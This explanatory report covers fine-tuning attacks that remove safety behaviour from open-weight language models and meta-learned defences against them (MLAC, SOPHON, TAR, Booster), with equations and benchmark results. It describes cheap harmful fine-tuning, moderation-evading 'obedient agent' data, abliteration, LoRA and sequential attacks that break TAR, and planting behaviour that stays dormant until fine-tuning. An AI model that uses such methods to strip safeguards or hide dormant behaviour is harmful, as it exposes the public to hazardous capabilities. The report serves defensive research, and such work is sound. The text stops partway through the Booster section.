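# Meta-learning and safeguards that survive fine-tuning: its use in defence and attack, and whether fast learning conflicts with lasting safety

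## Fine-tuning, meta-learning and what it means for a safeguard to last

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights or parameters, which developers set by training the model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model its knowledge and command of language, and shorter rounds of training then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the resulting open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, is the usual way to adapt a model to a particular job, such as summarising contracts. It is also one of the easiest ways to remove the model's safety behaviour.

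Here, a safeguard is a change to the model itself that makes it refuse harmful requests or lack hazardous knowledge. A filter that a company runs around its model does not count, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, and several attempts draw on meta-learning, which trains a model for how it will perform after later training as well as how it performs now. An attacker can use the same technique to hide harmful behaviour that appears only once somebody fine-tunes the model. Researchers have not settled whether a model can be easy to teach and still hard to make unsafe.

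### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Write θ for the full list of weights. Fine-tuning looks for a change Δθ that makes a new set of responses more probable. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, it minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the response that the model should learn to give. The sum is the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the new data. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Nothing in the formula mentions safety. If refusals depend on weights that the new data push around, the refusals change too.

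Full-parameter fine-tuning lets every weight move. For a large model this takes a lot of memory, and most people who adapt models use something cheaper. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction, so that the layer computes with

W₀ + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. The saving is easy to see in a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3: full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers in it, while a rank-4 correction has 98,304. For GPT-3 as a whole, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file that stores the result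 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can afterwards add BA into W₀, which leaves a model of the same shape and speed as before.

LoRA matters for safety mainly because it reduces the compute needed for tampering. It also changes what a defender has to defend against, because a safeguard that withstands training of all the weights might still fail against a low-rank update, or the other way round. A test that tries only one of them doesn't show whether the safeguard withstands the other. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards hold, therefore includes both.

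### Refusal, knowledge restriction and the ten examples

The two main kinds of safeguard leave an attacker with different work to do. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in the weights, so the attacker only has to train it to answer. Knowledge restriction, often called unlearning, aims to make the model ignorant of a hazardous subject without affecting its other knowledge. If the knowledge is gone, the attacker must find suitable material and teach it to the model again. If the knowledge is only suppressed, a little fine-tuning on related text may restore it. Testing the released model may not reveal which of the two has happened.

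Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 how weak refusal training was. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's servers without access to the weights. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment defined the problem that later defences are meant to solve. The team fine-tuned each model on 10 to 100 pairs of harmful instructions and compliant answers, then gave it 330 different harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

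| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, none openly harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

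The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five gradient steps on Llama. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned a general willingness to comply rather than just memorising ten bad answers. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, which rules it out as the cause of the rise in compliance. They concluded that safety training of the time made only fairly superficial changes to a model. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but a behavioural experiment cannot show where in the weights the change is.

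The datasets in the lower rows of the table are in some ways a harder problem. The "obedient agent" data teaches the model to introduce itself under a new name and to fulfil harmless requests with an eager opening phrase. None of the moderation tools Qi and colleagues tried flagged these examples. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday tasks that people used in good faith, yet one pass through either still made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The team offers two possible reasons. The model may forget its safety training while learning something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Higher learning rates (larger steps) and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, so the damage depends partly on how carefully the user trains.

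In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Many of these models are "abliterated", meaning that someone edited out the internal feature that triggers refusal. This need not involve fine-tuning, so a safeguard that resists fine-tuning would not necessarily prevent it. Some open-weight models hardly need their safeguards removed, because simple techniques can bypass them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used such techniques to get past the safeguards of one model with strong hacking abilities in 64% to 100% of attempts.

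Qi and colleagues thought meta-learning was one of the remedies worth trying. Peter Henderson, one of the paper's senior authors, had already tested it with others on smaller models.

### Training a model for what happens after training

Meta-learning began as a way to make networks easier to fine-tune, the opposite of what a lasting safeguard needs. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which uses two nested loops to search for starting weights from which ordinary fine-tuning can quickly learn a new task from a handful of examples.

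The inner loop simulates the later training. For a task i with loss Lᵢ, it takes one or more gradient steps from the current weights. With a single step of size α,

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop measures the loss at θᵢ′ on fresh examples from the same task, and adjusts the original θ to reduce this loss across many tasks. The program then discards the simulated weights and starts again from the adjusted θ, so only the outer loop's changes are kept. If Uᵏ stands for k steps of simulated training, the outer loop minimises the average of L(Uᵏ(θ)), whereas ordinary training would minimise L(θ).

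A small example shows the difference. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and there are two tasks: A, with loss ½(θ − 1)², is solved at θ = 1, and B, with loss ½(θ + 1)², is solved at θ = −1. With a step size of 0.5, one step of training halves the distance to the solution of whichever task the user picks. From θ = 0, a step on A leads to 0.5 and a step on B to −0.5. The loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 either way, so the total over the two tasks is 0.25. From θ = 1, the loss on A is already zero, but a step on B only gets to θ = 0, where the loss on B is 0.5, so the total is 0.5. MAML therefore settles at θ = 0, which solves neither task but is one step from doing fairly well on either.

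In this example, ordinary training on both tasks at once would also end up at zero. In larger networks, joint training and meta-learning can give different results. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) uses a family of tasks in which a network must reproduce a sine wave of unknown height and phase. The best single guess across all the waves is a flat line at zero, so joint training learns only that. A meta-trained network also starts with roughly a flat line, but after training on ten points from one wave it closely reproduces the whole curve. Two networks can therefore behave alike before fine-tuning and very differently after it. A defender would like to use this to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, while an attacker can use it to plant behaviour that stays dormant until the user trains the model.

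To adjust θ, the outer loop must know how a change in the starting weights alters the weights at the end of the simulated training. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, holds this information. For one step of gradient descent it is

I − αH

where I is the identity matrix and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature: how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. Over several steps the outer gradient becomes a product of such terms, one for each step, multiplied by the gradient measured at the end. Software can compute the product without ever writing out H, but it must work backwards through the whole simulated run. For a few steps on a small network this is manageable. For hundreds of steps on a language model it becomes very expensive.

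The first-order approximation treats the Jacobian as the identity matrix, so it takes the gradient at the end of the simulated training and applies it directly to the starting weights. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) still describes the method this way. In the example above, the Jacobian is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for both tasks, so leaving it out doubles the outer gradient without changing its direction, and the search still ends at θ = 0. When the tasks' losses curve differently, the approximation ends at a different point. If B's loss were one and a half times as steep, the full method would settle at θ ≈ 0.45 and the first-order version at θ ≈ 0.14, where the total loss after one step is about 12% higher. This is an example of a general flaw. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes that the approximation introduces a bias into the gradient that cannot be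 reduced.

In practice, the bias has often done little harm. On a standard test of recognising new kinds of image from one example each, Finn and colleagues got 48.07% accuracy with the first-order version and 48.70% with the full one, well within the margin of error, and the first-order version ran about a third faster. Nichol and colleagues explain part of the reason. For small steps, the outer gradient splits into a term that lowers the average loss and a term that makes gradients from different batches of the same task point the same way, so that learning from one batch also helps with the others. The first-order version keeps both terms but gives the alignment term half the weight it has in the full version. But their expansion holds only while the step size times the number of steps stays small, and someone fine-tuning a safeguard away may take hundreds or thousands of steps. The approximation's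 success in image recognition is therefore only weak support for using it in defence, where *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) relies on it to train a model against simulated attacks.

A defender reverses part of the objective, aiming to keep the loss on harmful tasks high after the simulated training and the loss on everything else low. Suppose that B in the example is the harmful task and that the attacker succeeds by reaching a loss of 0.125 on it. From θ = 0 the attacker needs one step. From θ = 1, where the model does A perfectly, the attacker needs two. To make the attacker need ten steps, the model would have to start 512 units from the solution of B, at θ = 511, where it would be very bad at A. With one weight, the model can hold out for more than two steps only by getting worse at A. A network with billions of weights can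 move in far more directions, and the case for meta-learned safeguards depends on finding some that slow the attacker without making the model less useful.

### What counts as tamper resistance

Tamirisa and colleagues turn this aim into a definition. A developer releases a model with a safeguard in its weights, and an attacker with full access to those weights changes them in any way that a limited amount of computing power allows. The safeguard is tamper-resistant if the changed model still scores high on safety across a broad range of strong attacks. The released model must also keep its general abilities, because otherwise a developer could achieve perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, which would make the model useless.

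A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it states the attacker's compute budget. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable budget, and they exclude attackers who would use a large fraction of the compute that pre-training took. The exclusion makes sense, because such an attacker could train a new model without safeguards, and nothing in the released weights could prevent that. But there is an enormous range of budgets between 500 steps and a large fraction of a pre-training run, and many of them are within reach of a company or a well-funded criminal group.

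It also matters whether anyone is trying to break the safeguard. Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a legitimate purpose and weakens its refusals without noticing, from malicious tampering, in which someone sets out to remove them. The Alpaca result is a case of accidental tampering, while fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples is a case of malicious tampering. In the following chapters, "benign" describes the purpose of fine-tuning and "harmful" describes its effect on the safeguard, so a single training run can be both.

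Accidental loss of safety is easier to prevent, because the user is willing to help. Qi and colleagues found that mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can require this mixture even when a customer means harm. The publisher of an open-weight model has no such control after release, and an attacker won't add safety examples voluntarily, so any safeguard against the attacker has to be in the weights when they are published.

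The distinction also affects how to read test results. Tamirisa and colleagues report averages over as many as 26 attacks. Hossain and colleagues try 40 settings for each pairing of a model with an attack and keep the most damaging one that lowers the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. An average over sensible settings fairly predicts what will happen to honest users, but it overstates how well a safeguard resists a deliberate attacker, who can try many settings, needs only one success and can then upload the result for everyone else.

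### The measures

For refusal, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. The harmfulness rate in Qi and colleagues' experiment is a strict version because it counts only the worst answers. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The quality of the answers matters because rough fine-tuning can leave a model that agrees to everything but has lost much of its ability to help. Hossain and colleagues found such models when they removed the limit on lost ability, and counting refusals alone would have made these models look the most dangerous.

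Most studies of knowledge restriction use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions test expert knowledge that surrounds hazardous information rather than asking for weapons recipes, on the assumption that a model without the surrounding knowledge will also lack the hazardous kind. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), earlier evaluations of dangerous capabilities were private and narrow, which left outside researchers with little to work with. WMDP is still in regular use. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses it to measure forgetting.

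Forget accuracy is the model's accuracy on the restricted subject, which the defender wants low. Random guessing scores 25%, so a score near that figure gives no evidence that the model has the restricted knowledge. Much of the knowledge may still be there, however, because training may have damaged only the model's ability to pick the right option. This is one reason to measure again after fine-tuning. Retain accuracy, which should stay high, is usually measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out the MMLU subject that corresponds to the restricted one, since a biology safeguard, for example, will naturally lower a model's biology score.

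Recovery time is the number of training steps needed to bring the suppressed behaviour back. Llama-2's refusals lasted five steps, if answering half of the harmful requests counts as recovery. The figure depends on that threshold, and also on the learning rate, the batch size and the data, so a safeguard that withstands 1,000 small steps may fail after 50 large ones. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other teams attack the same kinds of safeguard, the best last several hundred, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite.

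## Tampering Attack Resistance: training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues built Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) to meet their own definition of tamper resistance. The method fine-tunes a copy of a model on hazardous material, measures how the copy behaves afterwards, and adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. The team tried it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, and developers of newer defences compare their methods with it. Two earlier projects had tested the idea on much smaller networks, and their difficulties explain several of TAR's design choices.

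### Two forerunners

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set a demanding target. Someone who wants to adapt a released model to a harmful task should gain nothing from it compared with starting from random weights. For an attacker with n examples of the task, they write the gain as

max_f M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max_f M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

where θ stands for the released weights, θʳ for random ones, Dₙ for the attacker's data, f for a way of fine-tuning and M for the score on the harmful task. The developer wants this difference to be zero or less. Both terms are maxima, so the formula credits the attacker with the best recipe available within a budget.

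Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), looks for starting weights that minimise

L_desired(θ) − (1/K) Σₖ L_harmful(θₖ)

where θₖ is what the weights become after k steps of simulated fine-tuning on the harmful task. The first term keeps the desired task working, and the second rewards starting points from which the simulated attacker does badly. The outer loop also tunes the attacker's learning rate and the final layer that the attacker starts with, so that the simulated attack stays strong as the model changes.

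Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small text-classification network, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the network to still recognise a person's profession but be useless for identifying the person's gender. They first replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their". With the original pronouns, even a random network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, which left MLAC almost no advantage to remove. After 50,000 outer steps, they let an attacker try 50 combinations of settings, and repeated this search six times with different samples of data. At every amount of data tested, the attacker did about as well at identifying gender with the MLAC network as with a random one, and the MLAC network could still recognise professions.

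Sixteen simulated steps were enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. With no simulated steps, MLAC reduces to an older technique that strips information about gender from the network's current internal representations, and this made no visible difference once the attacker had fine-tuned the network. The comparison is good evidence that the simulated training produces the resistance, but it covers only one pair of tasks and a network so small that an attacker would lose little by starting again from random weights. The blocked network also learned professions from few examples faster than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but MLAC had already trained it on professions. Henderson and colleagues left open whether a blocked model would still quickly learn useful tasks that the defender had not chosen in advance.

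Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied the same approach to image classifiers and to a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. Each simulated attack ran for 50 steps with a random learning rate and batch size, and the outer loop summed the losses over the run. Like TAR, SOPHON uses the first-order approximation. In the main experiment, the team wanted to stop anyone from adapting a classifier trained on ten easily classified kinds of object to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes through the attacker's data, or 5,000 steps, the protected classifier averaged at most 15.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. The unprotected classifier reached about 85%, and a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Protection reduced accuracy on the original ten kinds of object from 99.6% to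 96.2%.

Deng and colleagues got a similar result with the diffusion model, which they had blocked from learning faces. After 20 passes, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

These results depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of weights. The attacker in the classifier experiment used momentum, which has one learning rate for all weights. With Adam, which adapts the step for each weight, accuracy began to climb late in the run. Deng and colleagues continued the attack for another 30 passes, and accuracy reached 75.6%. With Adadelta, another adaptive rule, it reached 78.8%. Both figures are higher than training from scratch achieves. The simulated attacks had used Adam, so SOPHON failed even against an optimiser it had been trained to resist when the attack ran long enough. The attacker needed 40 to 50 passes, compared with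 three or four for training from scratch. This delay is useful mainly against attackers who would give up before then.

### How TAR trains the model

TAR has two stages, and the first installs an ordinary safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use Random Mapping, which alters the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Each token (a word or piece of a word) gets its own fixed random vector, and training pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards these vectors. A second term in the training objective preserves the model's predictions on harmless text. For refusal, the existing safety training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct serves as the first stage.

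The second stage is the meta-learning. Tamirisa's colleague Mantas Mazeika, who co-led the project, described it in an October 2024 talk as adversarial training in which the adversary optimises the parameters instead of the inputs. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to handle misleading inputs, whereas here the adversary fine-tunes the model.

Each round begins with a randomly chosen attack. For biosecurity, the defender simulates six attacks, each of which adjusts all the weights for 64 steps. They differ in learning rate and biology text, and two start on harmless text before switching to biology partway through. The program runs the chosen attack on the current weights and stops at intervals, for example every fourth step, to compute a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe. The program computes this loss on hazardous text that the simulated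 attack has not trained on, because Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order meta-learning works worse without separate data for the outer loop.

The next problem is to turn a measurement at the attacked weights into a change to the original ones. Tamirisa and colleagues write the attack as a displacement,

attack(θ) = θ + attack′(θ)

and treat attack′(θ) as a constant when they compute the gradient. They call this a straight-through estimator, and for fine-tuning attacks it amounts to the first-order approximation. In effect it assumes that if the attack moved the weights by some amount from θ, it would move them by exactly the same amount from a slightly different start. The gradient therefore contains no information about how a change to θ would alter the attacker's route. If TAR makes the attacker's own steps less productive, it does so indirectly.

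A retain loss protects everything else the model can do. It has two parts, both measured on harmless text x before any attack:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second part is the squared distance between the model's current hidden states h_θ and those it had at the end of the first stage, h_θ₀. It holds the model's internal processing of ordinary text in place as well as its output. The full objective is then to minimise

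λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks and the two λs set how much each side counts. The program takes one step on the combined gradient and starts the next round.

Take again the model with a single weight, where the benign task A is solved at θ = 1 and the harmful task B at θ = −1. From θ = 1, one step on B leaves the attacker with a loss of 0.5. Starting from θ = 3, the attacker ends with a loss of 2, but the loss on A has also risen to 2. A defender who minimises the benign loss minus λ times the attacker's final loss would choose

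θ = (4 + λ) / (4 − λ)

so λ = 2 leads to θ = 3. The straight-through gradient doubles the attacker's side in this example, and with it λ = 1 is already enough to reach the same place. The weighting therefore decides how much usefulness the defender gives up, and the approximation can shift the bargain without anyone intending it. A larger network may offer directions that hurt only the attacker, and the retain loss is there to steer the search towards them.

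Simulating the attacks takes a lot of computation. In the 2024 version of the paper, the knowledge safeguards took 750 rounds, or 48,000 simulated attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the training on eight A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. To reduce the computation, they treat the points along one 64-step attack as separate attacks of different lengths. They also add up the outer gradients as they go, so the program doesn't have to hold every intermediate calculation in memory.

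### Making the attacked model uncertain

The tamper-resistance loss needs a definition of failure for the attacker. Fine-tuning lowers cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. MLAC does the obvious reverse and makes the attacker's cross-entropy as high as possible, but this turned out to be a poor definition of failure.

One problem is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. In the one-weight example, once λ reaches 4 there is no best starting point, because moving θ further away always hurts the attacker at least as much as the defender, and the search diverges. Deng and colleagues had the same problem in practice. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the network's final scores is the predicted probability minus the correct one, so it grows as the predictions get worse. An outer loop that makes predictions worse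 therefore keeps increasing the gradient until the numbers overflow. Deng and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with −log(1 − p), whose gradient shrinks to zero as p does, or with a loss that favours equal probabilities for every class.

Henderson and colleagues noticed a subtler problem. With only two classes, a network that always picks the wrong one has the highest loss, yet it has learned the harmful task perfectly, because an attacker only needs to swap the labels. MLAC therefore applies the best possible rescaling to the simulated attacker's outputs before computing the loss, which removes the reward for swapping labels.

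Tamirisa and colleagues saw a related failure in Llama. They capped the cross-entropy to keep it from diverging, but TAR still learned to raise the loss only at the start of the simulated attack. The attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps, then fell quickly and stayed low. The early spike increases the average loss along the path, so it partly satisfies the outer loop's objective even though the attacker finishes with a capable model. It is less clear why TAR failed to raise the loss at later steps. A plausible reason is that a confidently wrong model gives the attacker a large, consistent error that a few steps are enough to correct.

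They solved this by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If the attacked model gives them all the same probability, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76, and the cross-entropy on any text is also 11.76. The attacker can get a low loss only by concentrating probability on the right tokens, and high entropy prevents this whichever tokens are right. By the end of TAR training, both the entropy and the attacker's loss stayed high at every step of the simulated attack. Because entropy has a maximum, this term also cannot grow without limit, even at the weight of 4 that Tamirisa and colleagues gave it in the 2024 version.

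Maximising entropy is not enough without the simulated attacks. The same version includes a baseline that maximises entropy on hazardous text in the released model but does not account for later training. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions of WMDP rose from 33.2% before fine-tuning to an average of 60.1% afterwards.

For refusal, the attacked model should still say no in clear sentences, so uncertainty would be the wrong goal. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, and the outer loop uses direct preference optimisation, a loss that raises the probability of a preferred answer, in this case a refusal, relative to a rejected one. TAR thus searches for starting weights from which the model still favours refusing after it has been trained to comply.

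### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the three WMDP subjects and attacked each one with many fine-tuning recipes. The figures below are from the final version of the paper. Random guessing would score 25% in every case.

| Subject | Forget accuracy, no defence | Forget accuracy, TAR before attack | Forget accuracy, TAR after attack (average) | Retain accuracy, no defence → TAR |
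|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Biosecurity is the most informative row because undefended Llama scores well on it, which leaves the attacker much to recover. Existing unlearning methods did badly there. In the 2024 version, a model treated with RMU, the method Li and colleagues published with WMDP, rose from 31.2% before the attacks to an average of 57.7% after them. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the undefended model scores only 21 to 23 points above guessing, so good defences are harder to tell from bad ones.

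TAR lowered retain accuracy, the measure of general knowledge, by 10.6 points on average. Tamirisa and colleagues call the trade-off modest, but the loss is about a quarter of the model's score above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who wants people to use a model would find that hard to accept. Ablations in the 2024 version, which remove one component at a time, suggest that more than half of the loss comes from the ordinary safeguard, Random Mapping. On the biosecurity model, Random Mapping alone lowered retain accuracy from 67.3% to 59.7%, and the tamper-resistance stage lowered it further to 54.9%. A gentler safeguard might reduce the loss, but leaving the safeguard out altogether raised average forget accuracy after the attacks from 31.3% to 46.9%.

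The developer can control the trade-off between retained capability and tamper resistance directly through the weight λ_TR. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered forget accuracy after the attacks from 40.8% to 31.3%, but also lowered retain accuracy from 62.5% to 54.9%. This is the same trade-off as in the one-weight example, and it shows that TAR had not found enough directions that hinder the attacker without reducing retain accuracy.

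Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted the two forerunners, MLAC and SOPHON, to Llama. On the biosecurity model, their version of MLAC kept 49.1% retain accuracy, but forget accuracy rose to 50.6% after the attacks. Their version of SOPHON held forget accuracy at 28.3%, lower than TAR's, but retain accuracy was 27.2%, so the model had lost nearly all the knowledge it was meant to keep. Both methods needed substantial changes to work on a language model, and those changes were not made by their inventors. The results are therefore better evidence of the difficulty of moving to a larger scale than of how well the methods work in their original setting.

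In one experiment in the 2024 version, TAR trained the biosecurity model against simulated attacks of 64 steps, and the model then resisted an attack of 1,000 steps. The attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in 1,100. Against LLMU, another unlearning method, a similar attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss into the range where hazardous knowledge usually returns. Simulating longer attacks in training made TAR's loss plateau higher and longer. A model that only lacked knowledge of biology should improve as it trains on more biology, so the plateau suggests that TAR had interfered with learning itself. If so, its protection may depend heavily on how the attacker trains, as SOPHON's did.

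The refusal results are much weaker. The team measured the attack success rate by combining harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). It measured conversational quality with MT-Bench, in which another language model grades the answers.

| Model | Attack success before tampering | Attack success after tampering | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
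| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| Llama with Representation Rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama with TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

After ten passes through 541 harmful conversations, the TAR model complied in nearly two thirds of cases, 8.6 points better than ordinary Llama. Before tampering, however, it was more than twice as easy to jailbreak as the model it started from. Tamirisa and colleagues say that resisting jailbreaks was not their priority and suggest combining TAR with a strong conventional safeguard such as Representation Rerouting, which changes how the model represents harmful requests internally. As it stands, TAR makes the model more dangerous in the hands of people who can't fine-tune it and only slightly safer against people who can.

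### Can a protected model still learn?

The retain accuracies measure what the model can already do. Most people who download an open-weight model want to teach it something new, and a safeguard that obstructs learning could easily hinder them too. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this in the 2024 version by fine-tuning two TAR models on economics texts for 800 steps. The biosecurity model's score on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its forget accuracy stayed at 24.0%. The cybersecurity model's economics score rose from 56.8% to 62.2%, while its forget accuracy moved from 26.3% to 27.5%.

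So an honest user can improve a TAR model in an unrelated subject without accidentally undoing the safeguard, at least with this recipe, whose learning rate was a tenth of the lower rate in the simulated biosecurity attacks. The experiment has no matching run on undefended Llama, so we cannot tell whether TAR slowed the learning down. Some of the gain may also have been recovery of general ability that the safeguard had damaged. Economics is also far removed from biology. Teaching the biosecurity model about vaccines for medical research would be a much harder case, because useful and hazardous training would then draw on much of the same knowledge.

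### Weaknesses that the developers found

TAR's simulated attackers all adjusted the full set of weights, and the safeguard failed when the team attacked with LoRA, which trains low-rank corrections instead. This is a serious gap because many attackers would try LoRA first, and it barely affects an average across attacks. If one attack out of 26 restores biosecurity accuracy completely and all the others fail, the average rises by less than two points.

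Tamirisa and colleagues expect that adding LoRA to the simulated attacks would solve the problem, and they have some evidence. Intermediate versions of TAR broke down when an attacker fine-tuned on hazardous and harmless text in sequence. When training included no such mixed attack, forget accuracy averaged 50.2% across the full set of biosecurity attacks and 63.9% under the mixed attack. After the team added a 64-step version to the simulations, the overall average fell to 31.3% and the mixed-attack figure to 24.7%. The simulated attack used harmless text first and the real one used hazardous text first, so TAR's resistance extended a little beyond the exact sequence used in training.

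The same numbers can be read less favourably, since one type of attack missing from training was enough to undo much of the protection, and the team added it only because they had found it. A developer can patch a model before release but cannot recall downloaded copies, so an attack invented later works on all of them. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this and describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other measures.

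Their many test attacks were also more like the training than they might appear. Of the 28 biosecurity attacks in the 2024 version, only four used hazardous text from a collection that TAR had not trained on. The team had no unseen collection of comparable quality for the other two subjects. Most attacks varied the optimiser, batch size or schedule, and none used a higher learning rate than the simulated attackers had. The team had chosen many of the attacks early and added others that broke a version of the method. This is a sensible way to develop a defence, but it makes the final list a weak test of it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that evaluations in this field can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are.

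Tamirisa and colleagues weakened their claim before publication. They posted the paper in August 2024 and revised it three times, most recently in February 2025. In a 2024 version, they reported safeguards that held after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, treated 1,000 to 5,000 steps as a reasonable budget for an attacker, and included two attacks of 5,000 steps. In the final version and the one they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, roughly a tenth as many, and give 500 as an example of a reasonable budget. The average scores don't reveal this change because they hardly moved. Forget accuracy after the attacks rose from 31.3% to 35.2% in biosecurity and fell by about a point or less in the other two subjects.

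An attack that needs hundreds of steps is still a large improvement on the five that removed Llama-2's refusals. But the attacker does far less training than the defender. A 500-step attack is about 1% of the 48,000 steps that the 2024 settings use for simulation, and the attacker needs to carry it out only once.

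## Later defences: Booster, AntiDote, SEAM and PATCHER

TAR uses most of its computation on simulated attacks, with up to 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning for every update to the model it protects. Three later methods also aim to keep a model safe after someone fine-tunes it on harmful data, but they change the simulated attack. Booster shortens it to a single step, AntiDote uses a second neural network to produce it, and PATCHER makes it longer but reuses the result. SEAM instead tries to make harmful training ruin the model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), who surveyed fifteen defences in *A Few Steps Further*, call the first strategy anchoring and SEAM's strategy self-destruction. Except where another team is named, each method's developers ran the comparisons below themselves, including the tests of rival methods.

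### Booster: a single harmful step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, had in mind companies that fine-tune models for their customers. Their attacker slips harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary dataset, and the company runs the training. Booster acts earlier, during safety training, where it minimises

f(θ) + λ[h(θ) − h(θ − αĝ)]

Here f is the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals, h is the loss on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers, and ĝ is the gradient of h scaled to length 1. The bracket measures how much one harmful step of length α would lower h. For a small α, this is roughly α times the length of the gradient of h, so the penalty steers the model towards weights where h is nearly flat.

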